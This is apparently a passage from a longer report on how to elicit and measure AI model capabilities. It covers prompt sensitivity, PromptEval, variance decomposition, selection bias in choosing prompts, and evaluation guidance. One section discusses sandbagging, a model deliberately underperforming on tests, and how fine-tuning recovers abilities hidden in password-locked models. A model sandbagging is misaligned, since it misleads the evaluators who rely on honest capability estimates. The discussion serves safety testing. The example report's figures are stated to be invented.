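specificity = d + log((1 + n) ÷ N) − log(l)

Here d is the word's depth in WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific; n is the number of narrower terms beneath it; N is the total number of entries for that part of speech; and l is the number of senses it has. The middle term looks reversed, because it gives a word a higher score for having more narrower terms.

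Schreiter tested four models, including Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Large 2, on school mathematics, graduate-level science and a broad set of exam questions. Only five of the 24 correlations between specificity and accuracy were statistically significant. All five were negative, and four involved verbs. In school mathematics, the correlations for verbs were −0.89 for Llama 3.1, −0.87 for Mistral Large 2 and −0.78 for the small model Flan-T5-XL. Each correlation rests on only ten averages, and just the two strongest remain significant after a strict correction for running 24 tests.

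Even those two don't show that specific words confuse models, because replacing a word can change the question. In a check on 50 words, the program that chose each word's meaning in context was right only 79% of the time. General words also did damage, and Mistral Large 2's biggest loss from changing nouns came when Schreiter replaced all of them with words of low specificity. Much of the harm may therefore come from the replacement itself.

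The thesis also reports that models do best at a middle range of specificity. This finding is doubtful because Schreiter counted the correct answers at each level rather than the share that were correct. If most questions have mid-range specificity, most correct answers will fall in that range even if models are no more accurate there.

Together, the studies give some support for spelling out what a task requires and none for choosing narrower words. For example, asking a model to say how many mugs there are specifies what to include, while replacing "describe" with a rarer verb adds no requirement.

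### When can elicitation set an upper limit?

To show that a model can't do something, a tester needs an upper limit on C(m). Safety tests often need one, because developers want evidence that a model can't do some dangerous task before they release it. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examines what a tester would have to establish and covers two methods.

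One method is to prompt a "helpful-only" model, which its developer has trained to comply with requests, including dangerous ones. The tester must list the ways the model might underperform, argue that this training removed most of them, and show that the rest are unlikely. The list includes sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), reluctance to cause harm, and imitation of people. There is no obvious reason why a model would sandbag when counting mugs, but imitation could well matter for images. Human captions rarely mention a chip in a mug, so a model trained on them may leave it out.

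The other method is to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the task, and then test it on new ones. The tester must show that any underperformance also occurs on the training examples and that training removes it. Redwood Research expects a simple habit such as sandbagging to disappear after a few examples, as refusals do. If a model still never reported chips after training on hundreds of complete descriptions, that would be better evidence of inability than hundreds of failed prompts.

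Research on models with hidden abilities supports this preference for fine-tuning. Researchers create "password-locked" models, which answer correctly only when the prompt contains a particular string, and then try to recover the ability without that string. According to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), fine-tuning on a few correct examples can recover it. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) argues that changing only a model's input gives a lower limit on capability, while changing its weights or internal activity can give more cautious estimates.

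Even fine-tuning doesn't guarantee an upper limit. Redwood Research raises several objections:

- **There may be too few tasks.** If a tester has ten dangerous tasks and trains on five, the model might underperform on just one of the other five.
- **Human examples may be worse than the model's own methods.** On one set of research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as people did. Training them to copy people could make them worse.
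- **Trial and error may miss the best method.** Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, can't reinforce a strategy that the model never tries.
- **Tests of elicitation can only recover known abilities.** Researchers know what a password-locked model can do because they hid the ability themselves. They have no such check for an ability that nobody has ever managed to bring out.

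Fine-tuning can also lead to an overestimate of a model's ability, because it can teach the model something new. Harding and Sharadin treat the fine-tuned version as a different model, but they accept that if very little training is enough to produce an ability, the original probably had it already. Overestimation is a bigger concern for a researcher who wants to know what an unmodified model perceives in a picture than for a safety tester, who can tolerate some of it.

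Prompting alone gives weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability, because testers can try only a tiny share of the possible prompts. Suppose someone draws 20 prompts at random from a large pool and none works. If 5% of the pool would have worked, the chance of missing all of those prompts was still 36%. The tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 14% of the prompts in the pool work. Capability depends on the best possible prompt, which might not be in the pool.

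Better search methods help, but they can't guarantee an answer either. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that it is NP-complete to decide whether any text prompt of limited length will get a model to give the right answers, even for a single question. No known method solves all NP-complete problems efficiently. The proof concerns the hardest cases, so finding a good prompt for an ordinary model may be much easier. But a failed search still doesn't prove that no good prompt exists.

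Yu and colleagues also prove that text prompts can't bring out every behaviour that other methods can. The trained prefix described earlier might be an example, since it removed far more of InstructBLIP's hallucinated objects than written warnings did. A tester who tried only warnings would have seriously underestimated how accurate the model's captions could be. But a trained prefix can store answers, so its success is convincing only on images that weren't used to train it.

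No prompt can make a model tell two pictures apart if it converts them into exactly the same internal code. This could happen with a picture of a chipped mug and the same picture without the chip, if the software shrinks both until the chip disappears. This limit applies only to the shrunken versions, since a tool that zoomed in on the mug would give the model a different code, and the chip might then be visible.

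## How should capability evaluations report prompt sensitivity?

An evaluation should separately report how much a model's score varies when testers reword the prompt and how the score changes as the prompt becomes more specific. If testers tried several prompts and kept the best one, they should also score it on new test items, because the best prompt's original score is usually partly due to luck. Official guidance covers prompt choice well but covers the effects of rewording much less fully.

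### From one prompt to a hundred

In 2023, Sclar and colleagues tested several open models with prompts that included a few worked examples and differed slightly in format. On some tasks, accuracy differed by as much as 76 percentage points between the best and worst formats. They suggested that testers report this difference, which they called the performance spread. They also found that the formats that suited one model often didn't suit another, so a ranking based on one format may favour the models it happens to suit.

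The 76 points come from the most extreme case, on old models, so they are a poor guide to typical sensitivity. Mizrahi and colleagues drew similar conclusions from newer models and proposed averaging each model's score over many prompts. However, a test with 100 prompts needs 100 times as many answers.

*Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes both studies and presents a more efficient method called PromptEval. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, PromptEval accurately estimated scores for 100 prompt templates (the fixed text around each question) from only as many answers as two ordinary single-prompt tests would need.

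Suppose a tester has 100 templates and 500 questions. A full test would need 50,000 answers, but PromptEval might use 1,000:

1. **Choose the pairs.** The software picks a template with the fewest answers so far, then gives it a new question, again from those with the fewest answers. It repeats this until each template has 10 questions and each question has 2 templates.
2. **Score the answers.** Each answer gets 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
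3. **Separate good templates from easy questions.** The software fits a quality θ for each template and a difficulty β for each question, using the formula P(right answer) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − β)). A template that happened to get easy questions therefore gets less credit for its right answers.
4. **Fill in the gaps.** For each template, the software adds the number of right answers to the predicted chances for all the questions it didn't try. If a template got 8 of its 10 questions right and the chances for the other 490 add up to 343, its estimated score is (8 + 343) ÷ 500, or 70.2%.
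5. **Sort the 100 estimates.** The median shows typical performance. Maia Polo and colleagues interpret the 95% quantile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5% quantile as what someone unfamiliar with prompting might get.

The formula gives each template a single quality value, so it assumes that a template that helps with one question helps with all of them. This approximation is reasonable for paraphrases but poor for changes in specificity. A request for numbers should help with questions about how many mugs there are but do little for questions about their colour. To use PromptEval on such prompts, a tester could fit the formula separately to each kind of fact.

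The quantiles also depend on the templates in the pool. If all 100 are variations on "Describe this image", even the best may score far below a carefully written request for attributes, relationships and numbers.

### Which rewordings matter

Small changes in wording often matter less than changes in how a prompt presents the possible answers. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) tested models from four families (Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen) on three sets of questions about facts and three about opinions or values. They changed the prompts in seven ways meant to leave the task the same. For each question, they measured consistency, the share of prompt versions that produced the most common answer.

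| Change to the prompt | Factual questions | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Near-synonyms for some words | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Paraphrased instruction | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Different spacing, capitals or layout | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Different labels for the options | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Different order of options | 0.485 | 0.328 |

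A request to describe an image has no answer options, so the first four rows are the most relevant to image reproduction. They suggest that paraphrases would change relatively few of the facts a model reports, although a free description can vary in many more ways than a choice between four letters. A model can also be consistent by repeating the same error across paraphrases.

An average can also hide large changes on individual questions. In *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini a set of difficult science questions, repeating each question 100 times under each prompt. Beginning the prompt with "Please answer the following question" instead of "I order you to answer the following question" changed GPT-4o's accuracy on some questions by up to 60 percentage points. The changes went in both directions and cancelled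 out over the whole set.

Those 60-point changes are too large to be due to chance. With 100 independent answers per prompt, the difference between two prompts on one question has a standard error of at most about 7 points. Meincke and colleagues picked out the questions with the largest differences, which exaggerates the effect somewhat, but not enough to explain such gaps. A tester who reports only the average could therefore conclude that politeness has no effect, when it helps on some questions and hurts on others.

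The models also gave different answers to the same prompt on different runs, even at temperature zero, a setting that should make a model choose its most likely next word every time. When a question counted as correct only if all 100 answers were right, the models barely beat random guessing on most versions of the test. They did much better when 51 right answers were enough.

A model's processing can also change while its answer stays the same. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, measured how combinations of words in a question push a model towards or away from the right answer. If a combination has effect a under one version of a prompt and b under another, its instability is

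|a − b| ÷ ((|a| + |b|) ÷ 2)

This measure is 0 if the effect stays the same and 2 if it reverses direction. The researchers average it over all combinations with a large effect, then over questions and pairs of prompts. One question was which animal does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the prompt barely moved the joint effect of "lay" and "eggs", from 0.624 to 0.608, but the joint effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.518 to −0.059.

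In the case studies, 60 to 80% of the large effects reversed, more than doubled or fell by more than half even when the model gave the same answer. Across 50 open models, sensitivity was lower with training to follow instructions, more parameters, worked examples in the prompt, and a "dense" design, in which the model uses all its parameters for every word. The measure may help explain why a model is sensitive, but it requires access to the probabilities the model assigns to answers. Users see only the answers, not the internal effects, so an evaluation still needs to report how the scores vary.

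Newer models are still sensitive to wording. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) summarises tests of 14 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models from early 2024 to late 2025, working as agents on multi-step tasks. The agents often coped well with real faults, such as a service that failed to respond, but could fail when the same request was worded differently. Accuracy rose steadily over the period, while overall reliability, which includes robustness to rewording, improved only slightly.

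### Is the scoring to blame?

Some apparent sensitivity may come from rigid scoring. If a scoring program accepts only "3" as the number of mugs, a prompt that leads the model to write "three" will get a lower score even though the model counted correctly.

*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026), a study of medical questions, gives an example of this. The prompt described a 72-year-old smoker with a cough and asked for an answer in JSON, a structured text format, under the headings "answer" and "explanation". The model correctly chose chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. After Alkaeed replaced some words with synonyms, the model still chose the right disease but used the heading "My answer is", which a strict scoring program would count as a failure. After a change in sentence structure, however, the model chose the wrong disease, which no change in scoring could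 fix.

Rewording a prompt can also change the question. Alkaeed used software to find medical synonyms, and one example replaces "auscultation" (listening to sounds inside the body) with "stethoscope". A model that answers differently after such a change may be responding sensibly to a different question.

Other results are harder to explain by scoring. The polite and commanding prompts in Meincke and colleagues' experiment both asked for the answer in the same fixed sentence, so a program should have read both sets of answers equally well. Removing that request lowered performance, perhaps because the program missed some answers or because the models answered less accurately.

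When Kamal and colleagues changed the option labels, they converted answers to common labels before comparing them, so that "1" and "A" counted as the same choice, and still found inconsistency. Their result for the order of options is less certain, because they are less clear about how they matched answers after changing the order. If they compared letters rather than the options themselves, a model that always chose the same option would look inconsistent whenever its letter changed. That could help explain why the scores for order are so much lower than the others.

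Rigid scoring therefore probably accounts for some, but not all, of the reported sensitivity. Testers can measure its share by scoring the same replies twice, once with the strict program and once with a judge that accepts any clear statement of the answer. Suppose two wordings of a prompt score 80 and 60 with the program, and 82 and 78 with the judge. The gap falls from 20 points to 4, so rigid scoring caused about 16 of the original 20 points. If other software will read the model's answers, format errors are real failures, and the strict score is worth reporting too.

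### Two results to keep separate

The spread over paraphrases measures how much a score depends on the wording of the same request, while the specificity curve shows how the score changes when the request itself changes. A single range over a mixture of prompts combines these two effects. If "Describe this" scores 40 and a request for every object, colour, position and number scores 80, the 40-point range mostly shows that the prompts asked for different things.

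To measure both, testers can write several paraphrases at each level of specificity and test them all on the same pictures. CaptionQA compared short, detailed and very long captions but used only one wording for each request, so it can't show how much of the difference between two prompts came from their wording. Rewording may also affect scores more at some levels than at others. In the text-classification study described earlier, it changed multiple-choice accuracy far more when the prompts were minimal than when they were well specified.

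Four statistics are useful at each level:

| Statistic | Definition | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average score over the paraphrases | What will a typical user get from this kind of request? |
| Worst case | Lowest score among them | How badly could a user do through an unlucky choice of words? |
| Best case | Highest score among them | How well can the model do with a good wording? |
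| Range | Best case minus worst case | How much could the choice of wording have changed the score? |

The mean score is informative only if the paraphrases resemble what users write. The best score depends on how hard testers searched for it. In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) argue that using one fixed prompt for every model can mislead, because companies commonly optimise the prompt for each model they use. A buyer who plans to do the same needs to know how the models compare with optimised prompts.

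The range of scores across prompt wordings means little without the number of wordings, because the range grows as testers add more. If scores follow a bell curve, the average range is about 2.3 standard deviations with 5 wordings, 3.7 with 20 and 5.0 with 100. A test with 100 wordings could make a model look twice as sensitive as a test with 5 would. Reporting the standard deviation or fixed quantiles avoids most of this problem.

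Each level of the specificity curve should add one kind of request to the previous level, so that testers can see the effect of each addition. They should report completeness and accuracy separately, along with reply length, because longer replies tend to add false details as well as true ones.

### Splitting the variation into parts

Scores vary for several reasons, and each needs a different remedy. A description might be incomplete because of the wording of the prompt, because the picture is hard, or because the model happened to leave something out on that run. Some wordings may also suit some pictures better than others, as the politeness experiment showed for questions. Let P be the number of wordings, N the number of pictures and K the number of replies to each combination. The variance of the average score is then

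V = W ÷ P + I ÷ N + X ÷ (P × N) + R ÷ (P × N × K)

W is the variance between wordings, I is the variance between pictures (the test items), X is the variance that arises because some wordings suit particular pictures better than others, and R is the variance between repeated replies. The standard error is the square root of V.

Suppose the standard deviations are 2 points for wordings, 15 for pictures, 8 for their combination and 10 for repeated replies. The table shows what a tester gains from three ways of doing ten times as much testing.

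| Test | Wording | Pictures | Combination | Replies | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 100 pictures, 1 reply each | 4.00 | 2.25 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 2.8 |
| 1 wording, 100 pictures, 10 replies each | 4.00 | 2.25 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 2.6 |
| 1 wording, 1,000 pictures, 1 reply each | 4.00 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 2.1 |
| 10 wordings, 100 pictures, 1 reply each | 0.40 | 2.25 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 1.7 |

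Repeating the same prompt ten times hardly helps, because it reduces only the smallest of the three main sources of error. Using ten wordings helps most. Scores vary less between wordings (a standard deviation of 2 points) than between pictures (15 points), but averaging over 100 pictures already removes much of the variation between pictures, while the effect of a single wording isn't averaged out at all.

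Extra wordings matter even more when the aim is to compare two levels of specificity. If testers use the same pictures for both levels, differences in picture difficulty mostly cancel out. But with one wording at each level and one reply to each picture, the difference between the levels still has a standard error of about 3.4 points. With ten wordings at each level, the standard error falls to 1.1. A 3-point gain from asking for numbers would therefore be unconvincing with one wording but fairly strong evidence with ten.

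Which parts of the variation to include depends on the claim. If a company will always use one fixed prompt, variation between wordings doesn't matter to it. In its report AI 800-3, NIST, the US standards agency, similarly distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on similar questions in general, which has its own margin of error. The report uses statistical models called generalized linear mixed models to split variation into parts and to estimate how hard each question is. The agency tried them on results from 22 AI models on three widely used benchmarks.

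A prompt can have a large effect on a model's raw outputs, called logits, without having a large effect on its score. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, put 500 questions from each dataset into 12 prompt templates and tested open models with up to 4 billion parameters. The choice of template usually affected the logits more than the choice of question did. But if the logits for all possible answers rise by the same amount, the model's choice stays the same. To find out how much a score depends on the prompt, testers should therefore split the variation in scores, rather than logits, into the parts due to the template and the question.

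### Why the best prompt looks too good

Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts that are all equally good, each with a true score of 70. Each measured score includes independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, which is roughly what a test of 525 right-or-wrong questions would produce. The highest of 20 random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The best observed score will therefore average

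70 + 1.87 × 2 = 73.7

The prompts all work equally well, but the tester appears to have found one that adds almost 4 points. The lowest score will average 66.3, so the range will average about 7.5 points even though the model isn't sensitive to these prompts.

The solution is to choose the prompt on one set of items and report its score on another. The luck that helped a prompt win on the first set doesn't carry over to the second, so the winner's score on the new items will average 70. Rerunning the winner on the same items removes luck in the model's replies, but that isn't enough, because the prompt may have won by happening to suit those items.

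Retesting the best-scoring prompt on new items also gives an accurate estimate, on average, when some prompts really are better. Suppose the prompts' true scores vary around 70 with a standard deviation of 2, and the random error in the observed scores also has a standard deviation of 2. The best prompt's observed score will average about 75.3, and its true score will average about 72.6. Half of the apparent gain is real, and the prompt will keep that half, on average, when it is tested on new items.

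A range needs a similar correction. Testers can run one wording as many times as there are paraphrases and measure the range of those scores. If ten paraphrases have a range of 6 points and ten runs of the same wording have a range of 5, there is little evidence that rewording matters. Even with this control, a wording may happen to suit the particular items tested, so testers should also check any surprising gap between two wordings on new items.

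### What official guidance asks for

The UK's AI Security Institute uses a checklist for elicitation experiments. In the part on experimental design, researchers establish a baseline, choose a type of analysis, run a pilot study, and prevent information about the test items from leaking into the work on the prompts. They also record both positive and negative results in a standard format so that colleagues don't repeat failed attempts.

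Another part covers how to get good performance from a model. Researchers look for and fix obvious failures, check that the model is using its tools properly, and try every prompting technique that might help, including asking for step-by-step reasoning. In an image test, an obvious failure might be a length limit that cuts off descriptions, and a useful tool might let the model zoom in. The institute treats the more intuitive parts of this work as evolving norms.

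The institute considers the effort worthwhile because research suggests that elicitation can improve performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. It also uses elicitation experiments to estimate what malicious users with different levels of skill, knowledge and computing resources could achieve. A single best score can't show these differences, so testers would need a score for each level of effort, much as they need one for each level of specificity.

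The institute's approach has influenced international guidance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), which the network of government institutes completed in July, is for independent testers who use automated evaluations. It refers them to the UK protocol for details of how to divide test items into three separate sets:

- **An exploratory set** of perhaps 2 to 5 items, for trying things out by hand.
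- **A tuning set**, typically 70 to 80% of the items, for comparing prompts and settings.
- **An evaluation set**, typically 20 to 30% of the items, for the final score only.

The network calls failing to keep these sets apart one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It also says that the percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the absolute size of the sets usually matters more. If a tester with 525 questions keeps a quarter of them for the final score, the evaluation set has only 131, and a score of 70% has a standard error of 4 points, compared with 2 for the full set. The split removes the bias in the winning prompt's score but makes it less precise, so a small benchmark may need more items before testers can tune prompts on it.

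Under the guidance, testers should always score different models in the same way, but whether they should also use the same prompts depends on their aim. They should document every change to a prompt, including settings they later dropped, and explain why they made it and how it affected the results. They should also keep the full logs and record the model version, provider and exact prompt templates.

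These records would let a reader see how hard the testers searched for a good prompt. But the International Network doesn't ask testers to try several paraphrases of the final prompt and report the spread in scores. A tester could follow the guidance closely and still publish a score that depends on one unusually good or bad wording.

In January 2026, the US agency NIST announced AI 800-2, a draft guide to voluntary practices, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to Princeton University's comment, the draft discusses prompt sensitivity and warns that a statistical analysis may not account for prompt format. However, the two sources of variation the draft describes for the analysis are the randomness of a model's replies and the choice of test items. The Princeton researchers recommend that evaluations also report how performance changes when testers reword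 requests, the worst-case results, and the variation between runs. Their own tests used five runs per task.

The International Network notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Reporting the exact prompt helps with reproducibility, because nobody can repeat a test without it. Real users won't all use the tester's wording, so testing several wordings helps with external validity.

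### An example report

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, list many of the details a reader needs to interpret a result, including the model's version, how testers accessed it, its settings and tools, its output limit, the prompting technique and the measure. They also note that a model acting as a judge should ideally come from a different family than the model under test, since models tend to favour their own output.

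The following report applies these ideas to a test of how well a model describes images for reproduction. The model and all the numbers are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim under test | How completely and accurately the model describes the objects, attributes, relationships and numbers in everyday photographs |
| Model | Model M, version of 1 October 2026, through the developer's API; temperature 0; no tools; limit of 600 words |
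| Pictures | 405 photographs with lists of facts that people checked: 5 for exploration, 300 for tuning, 100 for evaluation |
| Prompts | Four levels of specificity with ten paraphrases each, fixed before the evaluation; one tuned prompt; full texts attached |
| Check for hints | No prompt names anything in a particular picture |
| Replies | Two per prompt and picture |
| Scoring | A judge from another model family checks one claim at a time; it agreed with people on 94% of 500 sampled claims |
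| Tuning | 20 candidate prompts; the best had a completeness of 83% on the tuning pictures; log of all 20 attached |

All the results below come from the 100 evaluation pictures. The margins are 95% confidence intervals that account for variation between pictures, between replies and, for the first four prompts, between wordings.

| Request | Mean completeness | Worst and best wording | Mean accuracy | Mean length |
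|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Describe this" | 41% ± 5 | 33% and 50% | 94% | 45 words |
| The same, "in detail" | 66% ± 4 | 61% and 70% | 89% | 210 words |
| Also asks for every object and its attributes | 71% ± 3 | 68% and 74% | 88% | 240 words |
| Also asks for positions and numbers | 78% ± 3 | 76% and 80% | 87% | 260 words |
| Tuned prompt | 81% ± 4 | One wording only | 88% | 270 words |

Scores varied by 2 points across ten runs of a single wording of the second request and by 9 points across its ten paraphrases, so rewording changed the score more than repetition did. At the fourth level, scores varied by 4 points across paraphrases, which was close to the variation from repetition, so the exact wording mattered little once the request was specific.

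Asking for positions and numbers raised completeness by 7 points, with a 95% interval of 5 to 9. This interval is narrower than the table's margins suggest because both levels used the same pictures. Mean accuracy fell by 1 point, so the extra content was mostly true.

Evaluators can report that the model can state about 81% of the listed facts under a suitable prompt, and that someone who types "Describe this" should expect about half as many. They can't claim that the remaining 19% are beyond the model. The figure to quote is 81%, the tuned prompt's score on the evaluation pictures. It scored 83% on the tuning pictures, and the drop could reflect luck in the choice of prompt, slightly harder pictures or both.

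If the test also turned the descriptions into pictures, the report would need to name the image generator and include several pictures made from each description. The generator adds its own random variation, which testers who made only one picture per description could mistake for an effect of the prompt. Code that draws a picture doesn't have this problem, since it normally produces the same picture every time.
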